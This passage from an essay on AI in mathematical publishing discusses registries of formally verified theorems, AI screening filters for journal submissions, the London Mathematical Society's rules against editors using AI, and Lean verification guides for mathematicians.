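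A registry could also name the people who have read the definitions behind each formal statement. It could add a link whenever someone publishes an explanation, so that mathematicians could see which checked theorems still lack one.

Automatic screening might save the most time. Tao imagines journals using AI tools to flag submissions with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent exposition, much as they now use software to detect plagiarism. He wants these tools only as filters and doesn't think they can replace human referees. A filter for exposition would be the least reliable of the three, because clarity is hard to measure and because authors could run the same tools and revise their text until it passed.

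The London Mathematical Society would have to change its rules before its editors could use such a filter. Editors may not use AI to review a submission, and it is misconduct for editors or referees to upload a manuscript to an AI tool for review. These rules are a sensible way to protect unpublished work, but they mean that referees have to read many machine-written papers without help from AI.

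Authors can do some of the checking themselves before they submit. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify a paper in Lean. Buzzard wrote in his introduction to the post that he would probably not have believed this in 2024. If journals asked for a formal proof where an author could reasonably produce one, referees could spend less time looking for errors and more time judging whether the paper explains the argument. Journals might have to help authors who couldn't afford the subscription.
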